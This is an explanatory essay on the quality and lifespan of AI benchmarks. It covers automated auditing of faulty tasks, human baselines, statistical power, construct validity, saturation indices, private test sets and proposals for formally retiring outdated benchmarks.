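Tu and colleagues found those defects with BenchGuard, a program that gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and technical set-up and asks it to look for contradictions. They compared it with human reviewers on 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had already corrected 24 separate problems. The best single model found 13 of them, and five models together found 20. The whole audit cost less than $15. All five models also reported a problem the experts had not flagged, which was that one reference solution dropped two samples even though the instructions didn't mention this.

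The five models produced 383 findings for those 50 tasks, many of them duplicates or minor points, so a person still had to sort them. The team took less than an hour to sort the 272 that matched no known problem.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was 13.2% in mathematics and 42.2% in safety tests, which often need more complicated grading.

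The team checked 56 of the major findings by hand and fully confirmed 73% of them, or 91% counting those that were partly correct. Because the sample was small, the rate of full confirmation across all major findings could be between about 61% and 85%. In a separate comparison, an earlier Claude model found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed. The auditor therefore raises some false alarms and misses some real faults, so the 25.7% is only a rough estimate.

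Removing the flagged tasks raised models' average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%. Scores would also have risen if the auditor had simply flagged hard tasks, but this is less likely because the manual check confirmed 23 of 25 findings on that benchmark. If the auditor is also one of the ranked models and tends to flag tasks that confuse it, removing those tasks could favour it over its rivals.

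Some audits look only at tasks that a model failed. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected data engineering benchmark, audited one agent's failures. On a sample of 50 results, the human annotators agreed closely about whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, with a kappa of 0.85. However, an audit of failures cannot find tests that accept wrong answers.

### Human baselines

A human baseline shows whether people can do the tasks and provides a comparison for a model's score. Its meaning depends on who took the test. For example, a score of 60% on MMLU is well above the crowd workers' score and far below the estimate for experts.

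*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, working under the same conditions. That suits claims about general human abilities, but for specialised work, the useful comparison is with people who do it. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, hired 24 experienced researchers and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two attempted each task, with the same time and computing budget, and the best attempt became the baseline. This baseline is higher than a typical expert's result and depends heavily on which few people took part.

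Benchmark makers often leave out details that readers need about human baselines. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks for models that work with images. Forty-nine included a human baseline, but only one gave a time limit. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, reports should give the number of human participants, their qualifications, recruitment and resources, and how their test differed from the model's.

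Even a careful human baseline does not show that people and models find the same questions hard. In *New Report* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) analysed the results of 22 models on GPQA Diamond and reported only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty labels and how hard the questions were for the models.

### Error bars and the number of questions

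Makers can also work out before release how small a gap between two models their test will detect. If both models answer every question K times, Miller gives the number of questions needed as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²) / K) / δ².

Here δ is the gap to detect, written as a fraction. The term ω² measures how much the difference between the models varies from question to question, and each σ² measures how much one model's score varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. The value 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap.

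In Miller's example, where ω² is 1/9 and the models' answers do not vary, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 970 questions. With 100 tasks, roughly the size of several tests in the current Intelligence Index, the smallest detectable gap is about 9 points by the same formula.

Running each question several times makes smaller gaps between models detectable, but only up to a point. For a test of 198 questions on which answers vary a good deal (σ² = 1/6 for each model), going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited repetition would lower it only to about 6.6, because the result would still depend on which questions were chosen.

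Some testers instead turn down a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are. The model may then always get a question right that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get one wrong that it used to get right 40% of the time. The results are repeatable, but the score is no more precise, and averaging over several runs can no longer improve it.

The standard error formula holds only if the questions are independent. MGSM, a multilingual test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions but only 250 problems, each in several languages. A model that cannot solve a problem in one language will often fail it in the others. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.86 points to 1.62. The standard error tripled on DROP, which has many questions about each reading passage.

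The appropriate width of the error bars also depends on the claim. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Error bars for the first are narrower because they reflect only the variation in the model's answers. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population. Neither kind of error bar accounts for errors in the answer key.

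### The ratio of signal to noise

Developers also use benchmarks to make decisions during training. To choose between two sets of training data, for example, they may train a small model on each and use the better set for a large model. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, a study led by Ai2, investigated which benchmarks make such choices reliable. They defined

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score,

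noise = standard deviation of a model's last few scores in training / their average,

and divided the first by the second. The signal comes from a group of models trained with similar amounts of compute. The noise comes from *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training, so it measures how much the score wobbles near the end of training and not how much a finished model varies between runs. If models score between 40% and 48% and the wobble is 1 point, the ratio is about 8.

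The team tested the idea on models trained on 25 different datasets. For each benchmark, it measured how often small models (60 to 750 million parameters) ranked two datasets in the same order as billion-parameter models did. The signal-to-noise ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation in this rate between benchmarks (R² = 0.626). Signal alone and noise alone predicted it poorly.

A smaller test can be better by this measure. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios had a better combined ratio than all 57, and small models' scores on them correctly predicted the order of larger models 2.6% more often. Heineman and colleagues also suggest that a low ratio may indicate faulty questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with many known errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about seven would be there by chance.

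For hard tests, the scoring rule can matter more. Small models solve few GSM8K problems, so their accuracy is a poor guide to which is better. When the team instead measured the probability each model gave to the correct answer, the ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0, and the share of pairs in the right order rose from 46% to 77%.

A high ratio means that the differences between models' scores are large compared with the noise, but it doesn't identify what causes them. The differences could come from training on multiple-choice questions, which caused much of the gap on MMLU. The main result also comes from small base models, so it doesn't show which tests best rank finished chat models.

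### A consistent test of the wrong thing

A test is *reliable* if it gives much the same result when repeated, but a reliable test can still lack construct validity. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, is an example.

In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", which is correct because the text has no information about who is strong. A model with a bias about men and women might answer "John", but a model that reasons poorly might too, and BBQ's accuracy score counts both as the same mistake.

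*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 48 benchmarks. The gender and race versions of the same bias test tended to rank the models more alike than different tests of gender bias did, so the individual tests were fairly consistent. But BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% range 0.07 to 0.23). A model that improves on BBQ may therefore have become better at reasoning without becoming less biased. Companies' announcements of new models often include BBQ accuracy as the only bias result.

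The other bias tests are an unreliable standard because they often disagree with one another, and general ability affects scores on most benchmarks. The correlations alone are not conclusive, but the wording of the questions is a good reason to believe them. BBQ also has a separate bias score, which developers report less often.

### Agreement with an older benchmark

If a new test ranks models almost exactly as an older one does, it adds little to the ranking. It may still be worth having if it is cheaper, harder or free of leaked questions. But strong agreement does not prove that both tests measure the abilities they are named after. Desai and colleagues found that a knowledge test and a reasoning test often agreed as closely as two tests of the same kind.

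Tests can also agree because they have the same format. In that study, sharing an answer format and scoring method predicted agreement more strongly than sharing a subject. One multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests agreed more with other multiple-choice tests than with refusal tests scored by an AI judge.

Weak agreement may mean that the new test measures something new, or just that it is noisy. A standard formula from psychology helps separate the two:

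observed correlation = true correlation × √(r_A · r_B),

where r_A and r_B are the correlations of each test with a repeat of itself. If both are 0.7, two tests of exactly the same ability will have a correlation of only about 0.7. A new test that correlates at 0.95 with its own repeat and 0.3 with a reliable older test must be measuring something different, though not necessarily what its makers intended.

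Tests of *over-refusal*, the tendency to refuse harmless requests, measured something new. Their results were consistent with one another, but models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on the over-refusal tests. Noise doesn't explain this negative correlation, because it would weaken a correlation rather than reverse it.

### Predicting results at work

Someone choosing a model for a job mainly wants to know whether a better score means better work. A company could test this by comparing several models' scores with how often its staff accept each model's output without changes. Checking whether scores correlate with Chatbot Arena votes is a similar test, but it uses people's preferences as the outcome.

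A study that validates a benchmark by correlation needs many models. With only ten, the correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. A mix of weak and strong models would also make almost any test look good, as in the comparisons with Chatbot Arena. A fairer check would compare models of about the same general ability.

Practitioners interviewed for *More than Marketing?* (2024) did not rely on benchmarks alone. They preferred tests designed for their own use and thought people should still evaluate the results, although many found this expensive.

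### What benchmark papers report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how often researchers make such checks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model reduced these to 522, and human reviewers chose the final 445. Twenty-nine experts then recorded how each paper defined, tested and scored its subject. The results were:

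| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions concerned ideas with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of all papers had a widely accepted definition. These percentages involve judgment, and agreement was moderate (average kappa 0.52) when a second expert read 46 of the papers. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

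Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- define the ability precisely
- keep other skills, such as following an output format, from affecting the score
- choose tasks that represent the whole range of the ability
- explain the limits of any reused data
- check for contamination and hold some questions back
- report uncertainty and use statistical tests
- study the mistakes that models make
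- explain why the score should count as evidence of the ability

AIME bans calculators, so its writers choose convenient numbers. A model that scores well on it may not do as well on problems with awkward numbers.

The team also applied the list to GSM8K and judged the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics. They would have made some changes, such as adding withheld questions and measuring reading comprehension separately from reasoning. They were more cautious about using the scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

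*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier checklist, covers the whole life of a benchmark, including its code, documentation and maintenance. At least two researchers scored each of 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, giving 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion. MMLU had the lowest average, 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. For 14 benchmarks, the makers had neither repeated their runs nor reported any uncertainty, and 17 lacked an easy way to reproduce the original results.

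All the criteria have equal weight, so naming a contact person counts as much as validating the grading program. Reuel and colleagues also left out construct validity because judging it would require specialists in each field. A good score therefore shows that a benchmark is well documented and usable, but not that it measures the right thing.

The team set up a website to add further benchmarks and correct old scores. In 2025, San Joaquin and colleagues drew on BetterBench for their proposals on retiring benchmarks, including a rule that a benchmark's name should always appear with its version number. Official guidance is newer. The US government asked for comments on a draft in early 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

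## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The eight cases lost relevance for different reasons and at different speeds. In the table, "time in use" runs roughly from a benchmark's release until leading developers stopped relying on it to compare their best models.

| Benchmark | Main cause of decline | What gave it away | Successor | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks and small prompt sets | Tasks unlike real requests, too few prompts | Raters preferred InstructGPT to models trained on public tasks | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena | About 2 years |
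| MMLU | Saturation, practice on multiple-choice questions | Newer models' lead at equal compute vanished after equal training | MMLU-Pro | About 4 years |
| GSM8K | Saturation, some overfitting | Scores above 95%, and drops of up to 8 points on new problems | MATH-500, AIME | About 3 years |
| Chatbot Arena | Votes that reward style, leaders too close to separate | The released Llama 4 Maverick ranked about 30 places lower than the version Meta had tuned | None, but the site added harder leaderboards | Over 3 years, still in use |
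| AlpacaEval and MT-Bench | Outdated baselines and judges, bias towards long answers | One sentence in the prompt moved a model's score by 41 points | Arena-Hard, then rubrics and panels | About 2 years, with some later use |
| IFEval | Training on its 25 types of constraint | Gains from training hardly carried over to IFBench | IFBench, then tests with conversations and rubrics | About 2 years |
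| SWE-bench Verified | Faulty tests, remembered fixes | OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks | SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI stopped recommending after 5 months | 18 months |
| Intelligence Index | Saturation of its component tests | Leading models' scores bunched together | New versions of the index | 83 days to 15 months per test |

Close scores at the top of a leaderboard suggest that a test no longer separates the best models, but they do not show why. In most of these cases, somebody found the cause through a comparison outside the benchmark, such as using new questions of the same kind or checking the tasks by hand.

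Whether a benchmark can be repaired depends on why it declined. AlpacaEval's makers could change the baseline and correct for response length, and auditors could mark the errors in MMLU's answer key. GSM8K declined mostly because models had learned to solve school arithmetic, and correcting the test would not change that.

The newer benchmarks in the table had shorter lifespans. Some of that pattern would appear even if lifespans had not changed, because a test from 2024 cannot yet have lasted four years, and the table leaves out recent tests that still work well. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives one to three years as the usual time to saturation.

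Well-known tests that declined are also a biased sample. Determining what share of benchmarks decline, or which designs last longer, requires a broader collection.

### Sixty benchmarks and one index

To build such a collection, Akhtar and colleagues went through 61 reports that major developers had published between January 2022 and November 2025 and found 190 benchmarks. They kept text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had reasonably current results, then added some widely cited benchmarks and a few to fill gaps, such as multilingual ones. The final 60 were between 1 and 114 months old and included MMLU, GSM8K, IFEval, SWE-bench and Arena-Hard.

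Their saturation index compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best model's, s₅, on a test with n questions:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = e^(−R²)

SE is a standard error for the gap between the two models, and R is the gap measured in those standard errors. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and it approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is 0.7 or more and very high when it is 0.9 or more. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

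The setting α determines how much the number of questions affects SE. With α = 1, SE is the ordinary standard error. The default, 0.5, replaces the number of questions with its square root, so a test with 500 questions is treated as if it had about 22.

Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on 500 questions. At the default setting, SE is about 7.1 points, R is 0.28 and the index is about 0.92, or very high. With α = 1 and the same answers from the same models, SE is only 1.5 points, R is 1.33 and the index is about 0.17, which is low on the paper's scale.

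### How far the headline figure depends on that setting

The same thing happens with real benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues give detailed figures for five of them, and the last column below puts those figures into the formula with α = 1:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
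| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

LiveCodeBench goes from high saturation to very low. When the team changed α from 0.5 to 1 for all 60 benchmarks, their order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 11 (18.3%) stayed in the same of five bands. Counting every question fully can only lower an index, so the other 49 must have moved to a lower band. The study is therefore much better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

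The team chose the default because test sizes ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest tests would otherwise have dominated the results. It makes sense to give large tests less weight than their size alone would imply, because errors in an answer key do not shrink as a test grows.

But the square root is only a convention, and it discounts large tests heavily. At the default setting, the index is high whenever the gap is below about 1.9 ordinary standard errors on a test with 100 questions, 2.8 with 500 and 6.5 with 14,000. The threshold for 100 questions is close to the usual one for significance, but on a test as large as MMLU, the index is also high for some gaps far too big to come from the choice of questions.

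Setting α to 1 without changing the bands would cause the opposite problem. A gap of 1.96 standard errors gives an index of about 0.02, so a benchmark could be rated low even though its first and fifth models were statistically indistinguishable, as with MATH-500 at 0.14. Two of the five benchmarks in the table (LiveBench and MATH-500) no longer separate the first model from the fifth by the ordinary significance test, while the default index rates three as high or very high. In this small sample, the choice of α and bands matters less than it appears to from the last two columns.

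### Age, size, authorship and answer format

Akhtar and colleagues recorded 14 properties of each benchmark and checked which were associated with a high index. In a regression that combined them, age and test size had the most consistent effects.

Larger tests had lower saturation indices, but the formula includes test size. The example with scores of 95% and 93% gives an index of 0.92 for 500 questions, 0.78 for 5,000 and 0.45 for 50,000. A link between size and saturation would therefore appear even if the gaps between models were unrelated to size. The practical advice still holds, since a larger test can detect smaller differences, but the result is not evidence that models improve more slowly on large tests.

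Older benchmarks had a higher average index, although the trend with age was not statistically significant by itself. The team suggests that scores converge because developers repeatedly try to do well on a fixed target, but acknowledges that the data cannot establish this. Ordinary progress would produce the same pattern, because the older tests were written for weaker models. The team also examined each benchmark only once, so the data cannot show how quickly each one saturated.

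Benchmarks curated by experts appeared to resist saturation better, but the paper lists this among the comparisons that the benchmarks' ages could be distorting. Experts may also write harder questions, and harder tests would last longer whoever wrote them.

The 28 benchmarks with fixed options and the 31 with open-ended answers did not differ meaningfully in saturation. The eight cases fit this finding, since AlpacaEval, which uses open-ended prompts, did not stay in use longer than MMLU, which uses multiple-choice questions. Multilingual benchmarks seemed less saturated than English ones at first, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

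### Why another study also found about half

Deveci and Ataman, who used a threshold of 80% for the best model's score, counted 27 of 52 benchmarks (52%) as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues found a similar share, 48%, but they measured how close together the top scores are, so neither result confirms the other.

The two can disagree, as they do for LiveBench. Its leading models scored around 79%, just below Deveci and Ataman's threshold, but their scores were so close together that the benchmark's index was 0.99. Conversely, Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index to benchmarks grouped by type of task and found that some tests with high top scores, such as the factual quiz SimpleQA, were less saturated than others.

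A benchmark can remain useful when top scores are well above 80%. MMLU-Pro still showed how far a newer developer was behind when the best score had passed 90%. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls a benchmark "already dead" if the top model scores 80% at launch, and recommends that new tests start between 0.1% and 10%, but the 80% threshold mainly measures how much room is left for scores to rise.

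A test can also lose much of its power to distinguish models before scores reach such a threshold. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that easy questions stop providing information first, so the share of questions that still distinguish models shrinks as models improve. If the five leading models all solve the same 350 of 500 questions, only the other 150 can separate them, even if no model has reached 80%.

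Someone choosing among ordinary open models needs another measure. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on recognising what a user wants, and called a dataset saturated if more than half of the models scored above 80%. On SNIPS, which has seven kinds of request, 32 models did. One of them had only half a billion parameters and scored 85.2%, although it did very badly across the tests as a whole.

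Deveci and Ataman also looked at the 25 benchmarks that no model had passed. Fifteen were released in 2025 and eight in 2024, and the two older ones both tested video understanding. Ten of the benchmarks released before 2025, or at least 27%, remained below 80%, so Deveci and Ataman's conclusion that models had passed nearly all of them is too strong. Their forecast that models would pass many of the remaining benchmarks within one or two years looks sounder, given how quickly models saturated FrontierMath Tier 4.

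For some tasks, 80% may not be achievable. Majumdar found that most writing benchmarks had a high saturation index even though their top scores were well below the maximum, and argues that scores on such tasks have a permanent limit because readers disagree about what good writing is. Akhtar and colleagues would call the same pattern stagnation, which a better kind of model might end. They cite the first version of ARC-AGI, on which progress resumed after such an advance. The index uses only the scores and the number of questions, so it cannot be used to tell which explanation is right. Inconsistent grading could also keep scores on writing tests low and close together.

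### Do private questions make a test last longer?

Artificial Analysis has been adding private tests to its index because they are harder to game. But Akhtar and colleagues found similar levels of saturation in public and private benchmarks, and their conference slides list private test sets under "What does not prevent saturation".

The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four had been highly saturated, the true rate among private benchmarks could have been anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Such a result would be compatible with privacy having either a large benefit or a considerable harm.

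Recent private tests show that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted 14 months. ARC-AGI-3 has a "semi-private" set of unpublished games, although the companies whose models are tested can see them. In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain found that the best reported score on ARC-AGI-3 among four leading models was 30.2%. The next month, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had saturated the benchmark with a score of 99.9%.

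That score depends on the harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The same private games are therefore still fairly hard with the standard harness but nearly exhausted with the other.

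Private questions can still make scores more trustworthy. Epoch AI withheld some FrontierMath problems from OpenAI, and without them it could not have checked whether the company's access to the others had raised its scores.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites an original estimate that 7% of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, about 18 months after the launch, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the corrections Epoch AI released the next month covered 42%. Publishing the problems might have exposed the errors sooner, though MMLU's questions were public for almost four years before the 2024 audit measured its error rate.

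Leaked answers were the main cause of decline in only a minority of the eight cases, so keeping test data private would probably have kept only a few of the benchmarks useful for longer. A fair test of the value of privacy would compare public and private parts of the same benchmark over several years, with the same kind of questions in both. SWE-Bench Pro, which has both public and private tasks, might allow such a comparison.

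Unsolved problems, such as those Adamczewski and Bloom chose for FrontierMath Erdős, protect a benchmark without requiring secrecy, but few subjects outside mathematics have open questions that a program can grade as reliably.

### Rules for retiring a benchmark

Most benchmarks fade from use without any formal decision. San Joaquin and colleagues propose a procedure for ending their use, with seven possible grounds:

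- saturation
- contamination
- an unbalanced set of answers, as when a model can score well by always choosing the most common one
- a high rate of errors in the answer key
- a task that no longer matters
- assumptions that no longer hold, such as testing retrieval with a single fact when real applications require several
- words or labels whose meaning has changed since the test was written

The proposal sets no numerical thresholds. The team wants the criteria to work like case law, in which earlier decisions guide later ones. Retirement can be partial. Benchmark makers might remove leaked questions or correct a few wrong answers, but they would usually have to retire the whole benchmark if it tests an irrelevant task.

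A benchmark's makers would normally decide whether to retire it, since they know it best. If they refused or had abandoned the benchmark, a government agency, an industry group or a public-interest organisation could decide instead. Whoever retired it would publish the reasons, a timetable, an alternative and advice on interpreting old results. The makers could appeal, and independent experts would review disputed decisions.

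San Joaquin and colleagues describe how this could work in the European Union. The EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act, would keep a list of retired benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons. Companies selling models in the EU would have to update their published evaluations within a set period after the list changes.

Such a procedure could be too slow. The proposal includes a fictional retirement notice for the original SWE-bench, based on real faults in the test. The notice is dated May 2025 and takes effect that November, with SWE-bench Verified as the recommended replacement. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified three months after the notice would have taken effect. Akhtar and colleagues likewise warn that official lists of benchmarks may go out of date faster than regulators can revise them. They suggest monitoring saturation continuously,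 but a fixed cut-off on their index would make retirement depend on the choice of α, as with LiveCodeBench.

The seven grounds also leave out some of the problems in the eight cases. None clearly covers a developer who trains a model on IFEval's types of constraint without using its prompts, or a company that tests many private variants on Chatbot Arena and publishes the best. A regulator could perhaps argue that these practices break an assumption behind the test, but that reading is so broad that almost any complaint would qualify.

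Retiring tests also makes long-run comparisons harder. If each new model is run only on new tests, nobody can tell how much of a change in scores comes from the models rather than the tests. Linked scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index are one remedy, although Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method as "just an early attempt". These scales need models that have been run on both old and new tests. San Joaquin and colleagues would allow researchers to keep using retired tests, which would preserve those links if somebody paid to keep running the tests.

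Developers of smaller models have a more immediate reason to object to a general ban, because it would take away benchmarks that are still useful to them. IFBench, for example, can no longer rank the leading models but still separates weaker ones. San Joaquin and colleagues partly meet this objection by recommending separate lists for different uses. A regulator could then rule out MMLU for comparing leading models but still let new developers use it.

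Regulators could not simply copy leading companies' choice of benchmarks, either. Agarwal and Jain point out that a developer may leave out a benchmark because of its cost or for strategic reasons, so a missing score does not prove the test is saturated.
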